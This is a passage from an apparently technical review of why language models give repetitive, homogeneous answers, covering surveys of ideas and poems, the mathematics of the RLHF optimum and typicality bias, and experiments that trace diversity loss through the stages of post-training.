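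Fewer surveys use list prompts. One that does is Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAFix*, who gave five models 81 design briefs covering products, services, strategies and procedures. The briefs ranged from an irrigation system to messages for a political campaign. Each model listed as many solutions as it could, in three separate runs, under several versions of the brief and of the prompt. These are the averages:

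| Model | Ideas per list | Mean distance between ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.4 | 0.485 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20.2 | 0.482 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4 | 0.464 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 0.431 |
| Qwen3 30B | 19.9 | 0.403 |

Grok wrote twice as many ideas as Llama, and its ideas were almost as varied, so it is the more useful of the two for a long list. Qwen wrote nearly as many as Grok, but its ideas were more similar to each other. The researchers ran Grok and Qwen at a lower temperature than the other models, as the developers advised, so the ranking partly reflects the settings.

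All five models leaned heavily towards digital and technological solutions, regardless of the brief. Carichon and colleagues take this as support for the hivemind idea, but they had no human lists for comparison, and human designers in 2026 might well propose many apps too.

### A million poems

A sample of ten or fifty answers can miss those that a model rarely gives. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) looked for these rare answers in about 1.1 million English poems. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models each write a request for every combination, so that the results would not depend on a single wording. Sixteen models with downloadable weights then wrote poems in response to the requests.

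All the models repeated themselves. Each used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and Mistral's Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Even the model that rhymed the fewest different words rhymed 3,794, so the models could produce many rhymes that they seldom used. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 published poems. The comparison is rough because the collection is far smaller and contains the work of accomplished poets.

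Some forms of poem were more repetitive than others. Matthews and Hamilton took pairs of poems by the same model, in the same form and on the same topic, and divided the number of distinct content words the two poems shared by the number that appeared in either. Haiku had the highest average, 0.159, and couplets the lowest, 0.082. A haiku contains few content words, so each shared word raises the score more. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that models come close to human variety when a request is rare or unusual, and advise users to be specific and ask for something unique.

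The poems also complicate the finding about size. Larger models rhymed more distinct words (a correlation of about 0.76 with size), and the two smallest Qwen models had the most repetitive vocabulary of the 16. Larger models seem to have a larger stock of words and rhymes, which is compatible with a stronger preference for one answer to a short question.

### Newer models

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on change over time, comparing three years of models from different providers. On the test of uses for objects, the mean distance between providers' answers fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the most recent. The decline was smaller on Infinity-Chat requests. Distances fell for both sets of prompts in all 1,000 random selections of models from each family, so the result does not depend on which models represented a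 family.

There is little sign that a single model's answers have become more or less alike. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between one model's metaphors on the same topic. This is in line with the 2025 survey, though the prompts differed and the pool included some older models, such as GPT-4o. In the fitness experiment by Deng and colleagues, however, gpt-5.6-sol's first ideas were much more alike than GPT-4o's.

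Studies disagree about whether newer models use more varied language. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models from 2025 write news text with less varied grammar and vocabulary than older models did. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) finds notably larger vocabularies in models from 2026 than in those from 2024. Both results are weak evidence about the diversity of ideas, because a larger vocabulary does not imply more ideas. Newer models do not appear to produce more diverse ideas than older ones, and the ideas from different companies' models have probably become more alike.

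### Claims about the world

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a large study, found improvement, but on a different task. It measured the range of factual and other claims in models' answers about 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. The researchers gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each topic, used another model to split the answers into 70 million separate claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. They then adjusted the samples so that each covered the same share of what the model was likely to say, and calculated the effective number of claims per topic.

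This number rose from older to newer models in every family except Qwen, with the largest jumps for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 scored highest of the models at 2,621, but the top pages of a Google search reached 3,110, which makes search at least 18.7% more diverse. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) instead describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but the shortfall from these figures is about 16%. Models made a wider range of claims with access to search results than without it. Larger models were again less diverse than smaller ones.

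The growing range of claims that Wright and colleagues measured is good for people who look things up, but it doesn't contradict the evidence that models' ideas are converging. An answer about the Berlin Wall can contain dozens of claims, so a model with more knowledge can include more of them. When the request is for one product idea, even a model with knowledge of a thousand products may suggest the laundry hamper every time. Wright and colleagues also varied the wording of their requests, whereas most surveys of ideas repeat a single prompt. Their measure doesn't check whether claims are true, so false claims could raise a model's score.

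### Answers that people disagree about

Post-training relies on reward models to score answers, so Jiang and colleagues tested whether these scores are reliable when several answers are equally good. They collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to Infinity-Chat requests and 25 comparisons for each of 500 pairs of answers. People often disagreed about which answer in a pair was better.

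The researchers then compared the average human scores with the scores from six reward models and four language models acting as judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the answers. The match was noticeably weaker for answers that people rated about equally, and for answers they disagreed about. Jiang and colleagues worry that a reward model that scores one of several equally liked answers higher will train a language model to produce that answer more often.

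Some of this drop is unavoidable, because when answers have nearly the same average human rating, any judge has little difference to predict and chance differences between raters matter more. The result shows that reward models are poor guides to close or contested choices, but not that using them made the surveyed models repetitive.

### Why different models agree

Jiang and colleagues suggest that different models may give similar answers because developers share data sources, or because text written by one company's model ended up in another's training data. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) adds similar designs, the common objective of predicting the next token, and overlapping post-training methods as possible causes. A survey of finished models can hardly separate these causes, because most of the models share all of them.

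Wenger and Kenett compared five of Meta's Llama models with models from unrelated developers. If a company's own data and post-training were the main cause of similarity, the Llamas should have been much more alike than the other models. The mean distance was 0.441 for the Llamas and 0.445 for the others, a difference well within chance. This suggests that the similarity comes from something developers have in common, but with only five Llamas the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

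The word choices in the poems seem to have both shared and developer-specific causes. All 16 models overused "light", which is consistent with a common source such as English poetry on the web. Google's Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. That difference must come from something particular to Google's data or training.

If models' output is less varied than their training data, shared web data cannot fully explain why the output is narrow. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared the two for OLMo, whose developer publishes its training data. On an entropy-based measure of diversity, the training data scored 310. OLMo's text scored 288 when the software sampled from the model's full probabilities, and 246 when it always took the most likely token. Some variety is therefore lost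 between the data and the output, but this does not explain why different models tend to give the same answers.

The evidence on synthetic data, meaning training text that other models wrote, is weaker still. Training on text from OpenAI's models could explain why DeepSeek-V3 resembles GPT-4o, but so could both companies' use of much the same web pages. Neither company has published enough about its training data to show which explanation is right.

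## Mathematical accounts of why a few ideas dominate

Researchers can use mathematics to isolate one possible cause of repetition at a time. They can work out which distribution of answers would perfectly satisfy a training objective, then check whether a few answers dominate that distribution even though others are just as good.

### What preference training aims for

RLHF trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, while a penalty keeps it close to the version it started from so that its text stays coherent.

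For a fixed prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability of answer y before this training and p(y) its probability afterwards. Training maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(p ‖ p₀),

where r(y) is the reward and E is the average over the trained model's answers. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the same answers. It is zero if training has changed nothing and grows as the model moves towards answers it rarely gave before. The number β sets the price of moving.

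The best possible result is

p*(y) = p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. The objective equals β ln Z − β KL(p ‖ p*), and since a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when p = p*.

The RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* calls this optimum the "reward-tilted reference". A large β changes the original probabilities only slightly, while a small β concentrates them on the answers with the highest rewards. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that without the penalty, the optimal model always gives the single highest-scoring answer, if there is one.

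### Raters who prefer familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025, not the group behind NoveltyBench) argue that a few ideas dominate because of the human ratings used to train reward models. They cite psychological research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure and find text more truthful when it is easy to process. If raters behave this way, the reward model learns to prefer familiar text too.

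As a measure of familiarity they take the log-probability of an answer under the base model, which has learned from a huge body of text what people usually write. The reward then has two parts:

r(y) = m(y) + α ln p₀(y),

where m(y) is the answer's true merit and α is the strength of the typicality bias. Substituting this into the optimum turns the second part into a power of p₀:

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ × e^(m(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

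Equally good answers have the same merit factor, so their relative probabilities depend only on p₀(y)^γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and the effect among these answers is the same as sampling whole answers from the base model at temperature 1/γ.

Take four equally good products, with α = 0.57 and an illustrative β of 0.1, so that γ = 6.7:

| | Laundry hamper | Smoothie maker | Bedside caddy | Drying rack | Effective number |
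|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.6 |
| After training | 87% | 13% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.5 |

The hamper starts out twice as likely as the caddy and ends up 2^6.7, or about 104, times as likely. This happens even if nobody thinks the hamper is the better product, because the bias breaks the tie.

Strictly, the formula applies to texts, not ideas. Suppose one idea has a single usual wording with a probability of 0.3, and another has four wordings with a probability of 0.1 each. The second idea is more likely at first, but with γ = 6.7 the first becomes nearly 400 times as likely as the second idea's four wordings combined. Ideas with a stock phrasing should therefore gain the most. Jokes are a likely example. In a case from Zhang and colleagues, five separate requests for a joke about cars all produced the same one, about a flat tire and a fork in the road.

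### The test on human ratings

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a data set with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers were to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, then checked whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating.

They fitted the Bradley–Terry model, which is standard in RLHF and sets the chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 at e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)). They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and at 0.65 using those from another base model, GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than the rival was. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness,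 the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

So raters did favour more predictable answers. It is less certain that this is a bias, because the answers were matched on correctness but not on other kinds of merit. A clear, well-organised answer may be both easier to predict and more helpful, in which case α partly reflects real quality.

In four other preference data sets, five smaller base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in 54% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not match these answers for correctness, and because GPT-4 made the judgments in one of the data sets.

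### From tokens to whole answers

The worked example should not have put 0.57 directly into the formula for γ. According to the paper's appendix, Zhang and colleagues fitted α to differences in the *average* log-probability per token, whereas the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens.

If every answer has L tokens, the sum is L times the average, so the corresponding α for whole answers is 0.57/L. That gives

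γ = 1 + 0.57 / (βL).

Meincke and colleagues asked for ideas of 40 to 80 words, and 60 words is about 78 tokens. At that length, with β still at 0.1, γ drops from 6.7 to 1.07. The hamper's share then rises only from 40% to 41%, and the effective number falls only from 3.6 to 3.5, so the narrowing almost disappears. If the answers differ in length, no single γ applies to all of them.

The bias may still matter, for two reasons. One is that β can be much smaller. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as a commonly used value, and at that value γ is 8.3 and the hamper takes 91%. (The comparison is loose, because β has a meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, and developers scale them differently.)

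The other reason is that real answers differ in typicality far more than these four do. The hamper is four times as likely as the drying rack, but spread over 78 tokens that is a difference in log-probability of only 0.018 per token. The published HelpSteer figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 per token between paired answers. At β = 0.1, a gap that large would multiply the odds in favour of the more typical answer by 33 to 47.

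Typicality bias could therefore push a model strongly towards stock phrasing but hardly affect its choice between two products with equally predictable descriptions. HelpSteer supports the claim that α is positive but doesn't measure how much of the clustering of ideas α explains.

### Collapse without biased raters

GX-Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming anything about raters. They compare two answers at the optimum, where Z cancels out:

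ln(p*(y₁)/p*(y₂)) = ln(p₀(y₁)/p₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

Suppose two ideas start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher. When the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the higher-reward idea ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other. When β is 0.001, it ends up about 10⁴³ times as likely. A reward model rarely gives two answers the same score, so with a weak penalty even a trivial difference can make one answer far more likely than the other. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models are unreliable when the choice is close, so the higher score may be due to chance.

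Equal rewards avoid this problem but do not add variety. In training on mathematics, a correct answer usually earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Under the formula, training makes wrong answers less likely, but if one correct solution starts out 15 times as likely as another, it stays 15 times as likely at any β.

When two answers differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines whether the more familiar answer or the higher-reward one ends up more likely. In one simulation, the familiar answer had a log-probability of −4.05 and a reward of 0.75, while the rarer answer had a log-probability of −5.95 and a reward of 1.0. According to the formula, the two should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the rarer answer overtook the familiar one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

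The typicality account is a special case of this formula, in which the reward gap is α times the gap in log-probability. The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose does the reverse. Every answer above a quality threshold gets the reward

r(z) + β (ln p₀(z) − ln p₀(y)),

where z is the good answer that the starting model favours most. For the drying rack, with β = 0.1, the bonus over the hamper is 0.14. In the notation of the typicality account, this amounts to α = −β, so γ is 0 and all the good answers become equally likely. The researchers report that the method improved both diversity and quality in language models and in models that generate molecules.

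*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a sound proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but "collapse" there means that some answers end up with a probability of zero, or that few answers survive. The drying rack in the table above still has a probability of about 0.01%, so it survives by this definition, although a user would need about 12,000 fresh sessions to see it once.

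### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) want a model to give each answer in proportion to how many people prefer it. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, the model should give the two answers 51% and 49% of the time, but maximising the reward alone makes it give the majority's answer every time.

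The KL penalty does not fix this, even with a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly. For two answers, the trained model's share for each is proportional to

(share under the starting model) × e^(r/β).

One of Xiao and colleagues' prompts asks for a drink suggestion. Suppose the starting model suggests coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%, while 51% of people prefer tea. At β = 1, the trained model still suggests coffee about 90% of the time, as the starting model did. At β = 0.01, it suggests tea 86% of the time, which greatly exaggerates the small majority. If the starting model almost never gives one of the answers, the model trained at β = 1 almost never gives it either, even though some people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

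Xiao and colleagues looked for such lopsided cases in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. Under the starting model, one answer often had nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since the probability of a text shrinks with every added token. This weakens the result as evidence about ideas, because a long description of tea can be far less probable than a short one of coffee even if the model suggests both drinks equally often.

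Their solution replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, applied only to texts to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability, because otherwise the bonus would also encourage nonsense. Their measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. Matching preferences more closely does not necessarily add variety, however. In the runs at β = 0.1, the entropy of the model's output was slightly lower with the new method (0.82 to 0.90, depending on the setting) than with ordinary RLHF (0.92).

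*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) traces the amplification of majority views to two separate jobs that the KL penalty does at once:

−KL(p ‖ p₀) = H(p) + E[ln p₀(y)].

The entropy H(p) rewards variety, and the other term rewards text that is likely under the starting model. Both have the weight β. If the weights were a for entropy and b for likelihood, the optimum would be proportional to p₀(y)^(b/a) × e^(r(y)/a). Typicality bias raises b from β to β + α and leaves a at β, so the exponent b/a becomes (β + α)/β, which also gives γ. To correct this, the paper sets the two weights separately.

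### When the model cannot reach the optimum

All these formulas assume that training finds the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the case where the model cannot represent that distribution, and finds that even equal rewards can then cause collapse.

Imagine a starting model that writes an unusable idea 5% of the time and a laundry hamper 38% of the time. Usable ideas earn 1 and unusable ones 0. The table compares three possible outcomes of training, using the objective E[r] − β KL:

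| Outcome of training | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Always the hamper | 0.903 | 0.990 |
| Drops the unusable ideas, keeps the rest in proportion | 0.995 | 0.999 |

The last outcome is best at either β. A model that can't separate usable from unusable ideas that cleanly has to choose between the other two, and with the weaker penalty it does better by always suggesting the hamper. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction, and how often real language models face such a choice is unknown.

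*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also argues that collapse can happen without biased raters. It studies how probabilities change during training that maximises expected reward, and concludes that this objective, not just too little exploration, causes collapse onto a few solutions of similar quality.

### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts agree on a good deal. In most of them the starting model's favourites have an advantage, and a weak penalty allows small differences in reward to have large effects. They can also all be true at once, since a reward model may have a typicality bias as well as random errors. They differ in which of several equally good ideas should win:

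| Cause | Rewards of the four products | Expected winner |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality bias | Higher for more probable texts | The base model's favourite |
| Small errors in the reward model | One slightly ahead for no good reason | The product that is ahead |
| None, and training reaches the optimum | Equal | None, the shares stay the same |
| None, but the optimum is out of reach | Equal | A product the model can describe without mistakes |

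For instance, if the drying rack had a reward 0.05 higher than the others, the formula at β = 0.01 would raise its share from 10% to 94%, even though it was the base model's least likely choice. A researcher could therefore record which ideas the base model prefers and check whether the same ones dominate after training. A stronger test would be to subtract the typicality term from the rewards, train again and measure how much variety returns. Training with equal rewards for all acceptable answers would show whether models' output becomes less varied even without human ratings.

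*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. This is slight, indirect evidence against the typicality account, in which the model learns from a reward that favours such writing. But a model could learn to write predictable text without learning to prefer it. The account also concerns which text the reward model scores highly, and the reward model is a separate network.

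Skobelev and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers. They compared the chance that two of the model's answers match with the chance that two answers from the population that supplied the examples match. They proved that the difference cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the population's distribution to the model's. The model's variety must therefore approach the population's as the model learns the population's answers more accurately. With limited data, the model can be either too repetitive or too varied. More data should reduce repetition that comes from small samples but not repetition that is built into the RLHF optimum, which gives another way to distinguish the two causes.

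### One answer, a list or a distribution

So far, y has been a single answer. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to prompts that ask for several. They claim that a collapsed model gives the most probable response to whatever it is asked, so different kinds of request lead to different modes:

| Request | Most probable response | Chance of each of the four products, if one is then picked from the response |
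|---|---|---|
| One product | The base model's favourite | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| A list of four products | One typical list | 25% each |
| Four products with their probabilities | One typical list with numbers attached | At best 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% |

The last kind of request is verbalized sampling, which gives the paper its name.

The proof makes strong assumptions. It treats the model as completely collapsed, so that each prompt has only one possible response. It assumes that the user picks at random from a plain list, and according to the stated probabilities from a list that includes them. It also assumes that the items on a list are distinct, because the prompt requires it.

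For the third request, the proof shows only that a response *could* contain the base model's probabilities, not that the model will state them accurately. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on this accuracy. If each stated probability is off by at most ε, so is the resulting distribution. In support, they report that when they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states, its stated probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a public collection of training text.

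The argument also implies less variety than it may seem to. In the table, the plain list has an effective number of 4 and the list with probabilities has 3.6, so adding probabilities brings the answers closer to the base model's distribution without making them more diverse. If the model were completely collapsed, every user who sent the list prompt would get the same four products, so diversity would be high within each session but zero across sessions.

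The proof also does not explain why lists cluster around a theme. A foldable desk and a foldable stool count as distinct items, so a list of twenty foldable things would still satisfy the proof.

### Why a list avoids repeats but keeps its theme

Both must come from the way each idea depends on the ones before it. A model learns from existing lists, which rarely repeat an item but usually stay on one subject.

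Suppose that half of the product lists in the training text are about small rooms, and 80% of their items save space. The other half are general lists, and 20% of their items save space. The first product has a 50% chance of saving space. If the first four products all save space, the odds that the list is about small rooms are 4⁴ to 1, or 256 to 1, and the fifth product has about an 80% chance of saving space.

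Once a laundry hamper is on the list, the probability of a second one falls almost to zero. The lost probability goes to the remaining products, and most of the likely ones are also space-savers, so the model suggests a foldable desk.

This also links the two kinds of diversity. A model that suggests a hamper first in nearly every session will tend to follow the same theme in all of them, so a narrow choice of first idea affects the whole list. Preference training may strengthen the effect if its optimum applies to whole lists. Suppose the base model is 1.5 times as likely to produce a particular list that stays on its theme as one that changes subject halfway. With γ = 6.7, the trained model would be 15 times as likely to produce it, though the earlier doubts about the size of γ also apply here.

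Deng and colleagues also expect longer descriptions to make fixation worse. A full paragraph about a smart jump rope's sensors, app and progress charts gives the next idea many more tokens to resemble than the title "smart jump rope" does. This is one reason they expect draft-and-revise prompting, which starts with short titles, to help.

Direct evidence on the balance between the two effects is limited. In the fitness experiment, the push away from repeats was the stronger of the two. Zhang and colleagues found the same direction with poems and stories. On their embedding measure, averaged over nine models, the diversity of poems was 11.4% when each came from a fresh session, 14.9% when the model wrote them turn by turn and 18.3% when it wrote several in one reply. For stories, fresh sessions gave 22.3% and lists 29.6%. (The list figures pool several replies, so they mix diversity within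 and across sessions.)

Having the earlier answers in context cannot be the only reason for these gains. OpenAI's o3 scored 13.2% when it wrote each poem in a fresh session, 14.0% when it wrote them turn by turn, and 26.8% when it wrote them as a list, yet the earlier poems were in context for both the turn-by-turn and list methods. A likely explanation is that a model can plan the poems to be different when it is given the number of poems at the start.

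The pull towards a theme is harder to observe. The closest existing test used personas, which stay in the model's context for the whole session. Deng and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o the persona of an ordinary person increased fixation, meaning each new idea in a session added fewer new categories. So text in the context can narrow the range of later ideas, but a persona is an instruction, not an earlier idea. A more direct test would give the same model different sets of four opening ideas, chosen at random, and measure how closely the fifth idea follows each set.

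## Experiments on which part of training narrows the output

If typicality bias is the main reason that models repeat themselves, most of the loss of variety should occur when developers train the model on human preferences. Researchers can test this by measuring variety after each stage of training, because a few developers release the intermediate models. Comparing only the base model with the finished chat model would not show which of the several stages between them caused the loss.

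Earlier studies had linked post-training to narrower output. According to Skobelev and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both among summaries of the same text and across different texts, but made no meaningful difference on instruction following. Murthy and colleagues (2024) found that models covered a narrower range of viewpoints or concepts after alignment, the training that fits a model to people's preferences.

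### Diversity after each stage

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the typicality account, measured how much diversity the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 lost during training. The model went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. When they simply requested one poem at a time, diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO.

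Supervised fine-tuning, which came before any training on preferences, lowered variety by 24.6 points, and DPO then lowered it by another 10.0. The proportional losses were about equal, since fine-tuning removed 54% of the variety and DPO removed 48% of what was left.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, through the same three training stages. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised examples, about 2.3 million, came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version answers directly, and its 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers drew 16 answers and measured the average distance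 between them.

The table shows some of the results next to those for Tulu 3, with all scores multiplied by 100. The two studies used different embedding models, so only the drops along each row can be compared.

| Model and task | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, poems | 45.4 | 20.8 | 10.8 | – |
| Olmo 3 Think, stories | 54.0 | 24.0 | 20.5 | 19.9 |
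| Olmo 3 Instruct, stories | 54.0 | 27.6 | 22.5 | 20.2 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, one-sentence news summaries | 45.1 | 28.2 | 8.3 | 8.1 |

The studies largely agree on creative writing. The models lost about half their variety by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and DPO removed a smaller share of the original variety. In news summaries from the Instruct version, however, DPO removed slightly more than supervised fine-tuning did.

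Averaged over all 15 tasks, the Think version lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and 4% in DPO, then regained 4% in reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues report losses of 38%, 23% and 5% for the Instruct version at the same stages. But its supervised fine-tuning started from the Think version that had already lost 62%, so that stage raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%, and DPO then cut it to 39%. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore reduce or increase diversity, depending on the examples and the model it starts from.

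This largely explains why researchers have blamed different stages of training. DPO can remove little diversity from a model that two teachers have already narrowed, but much more from one whose output still varies somewhat. The experiment can't fully separate the causes, because the two versions also differed in their preference data.

Reinforcement learning alone reduced diversity only slightly. When the developers applied it directly to the base model, with automatic checks as the main source of reward, the resulting models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. They kept practically all of it on stories, but a language model acting as judge did not prefer their stories to the base model's, whereas it preferred those of the fully trained versions more than 97% of the time. Because reinforcement learning alone did not improve the stories by this measure, the experiment provides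 little evidence about whether better stories have to be more alike.

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the fall remained for mathematics and less than 10% for one set of programming problems.

They also tested whether the Think version's written reasoning was making its answers similar, by having it answer without any. They conclude that diversity did not recover, which is true for most tasks. But in their own figures, diversity doubled on summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, and also rose on summaries of news articles. Quality fell sharply on at least one of the news tasks, so the extra variety may not have been worth having.

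### Narrow examples

A model that imitates example answers learns which subjects the examples favour as well as how to phrase an answer. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They used short stories labelled by topic to build training sets of about 200,000 stories each, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics, and fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set. Models trained on fewer topics wrote stories about fewer topics, and the same was true of the stories' personas.

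This is the most direct evidence that supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's output without any human ratings. It may also explain why larger post-trained models are often more repetitive. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training they told less varied ones. Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the narrow examples more closely. In their training runs, models that predicted held-out examples better wrote less varied stories, and adding more examples reduced the variety further.

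Typicality bias may still enter indirectly, because many supervised examples are the output of other chat models that may have been trained on human preferences.

### Elias in the lighthouse

Some repeated ideas are harder to explain by narrow training examples. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small Olmo model, using bare requests such as "Tell me a story". In 88.3% of the stories, at least one of just 11 words appeared. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories and the name Elias in 26.5%.

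Since the training data of Olmo 3 is public, they could look for the source. These are the rates per million words for three of the 11:

| Word | The models' stories | Novels, 2007–2021 | Stories in Olmo 3's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 10.1 |

Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data (about 4%) used any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the supervised examples to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the frequency of the words in the data does not explain how often the models use them. They suspect, but did not test, that post-training steers models away from the many training stories with copyrighted characters or adult content, which leaves Elias as a safe choice.

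The comparison pools stories that answer all kinds of requests. Much of the collection is fan fiction about cartoons and video games, which a model would probably not imitate when the request mentions neither. The lighthouse stories were most concentrated in generic fiction, so they may make up far more than 4% of the answers to a request that gives no details.

A small share can also grow if training sharpens the distribution. Suppose one kind of story makes up 1% of the total and 990 other kinds make up 0.1% each. Raising each probability to the third power, as typicality bias might do, increases the first kind's share from 1% to 50%, because each of the others is only a tenth as common. Testing whether the 3,053 stories matter at all would require retraining the model without them.

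### The chat template

Chat software wraps every message in a template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn begins and where the assistant should answer. These markers appear throughout post-training but rarely before it. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) gave five post-trained models the same instructions with and without the template to test whether the markers themselves reduce variety.

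The answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons (nine tasks for each model). For one set of short stories, the average distance between answers from Llama 3 8B doubled from 0.192 to 0.385 when the template was removed. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little. Plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant" still reduced variety, so a model can detect a chat format without the exact markers.

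A bare instruction seems to undo part of post-training, including the useful part. Yun and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B with the template and then testing it both ways. They also trained a second copy that never saw a template:

| Training and test | Diversity of stories | Correct answers in school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Template in both | 0.425 | 39% |
| Template in training only | 0.551 | 24% |
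| No template in either | 0.526 | 44% |

The copy in the last row, which had no template, kept most of the extra variety and was better at mathematics. But its gain in variety was small on two other story tasks (0.365 to 0.398 on one of them), and it solved fewer programming problems. The template probably adds to the narrowing that comes from the examples, but narrowing can occur without it.

### Keeping the subjects of pretraining

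If narrow examples cause the problem, a model's output should stay varied when the model learns from the examples how to write but not what to write about. Springer and colleagues designed annotation-anchored training, which separates the two.

One experiment starts by changing the pretraining data. A language model reads each passage of the training text and writes a few tags for it, such as its topic, location, main action and the people involved. The tags go in front of the passage, so the model being trained learns to predict suitable tags from the preceding text and then to write a passage that fits them.

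In fine-tuning, each example consists of a prompt x, tags z that describe the answer, and the answer y. Ordinary training on this sequence would minimise

−ln p(z | x) − ln p(y | x, z).

The first term teaches the model which tags are common in the examples, and the second teaches it to write a good answer once the tags are fixed. Springer and colleagues drop the first term, except in a small share of examples where the model still practises the format of the tags. Without the first term, a model trained mostly on examples about storage products would get better at describing a storage product but would not learn to choose one more often.

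When someone uses the finished model, it draws tags first and then writes an answer to match, and the software can hide the tags. The tags should come from roughly the range that the model learned in pretraining. They might still drift, because the same parameters produce both tags and answers, so the results matter more than the design. The table gives the average entropy of eight features of the models' stories, such as genre, location and the main character's name:

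| | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
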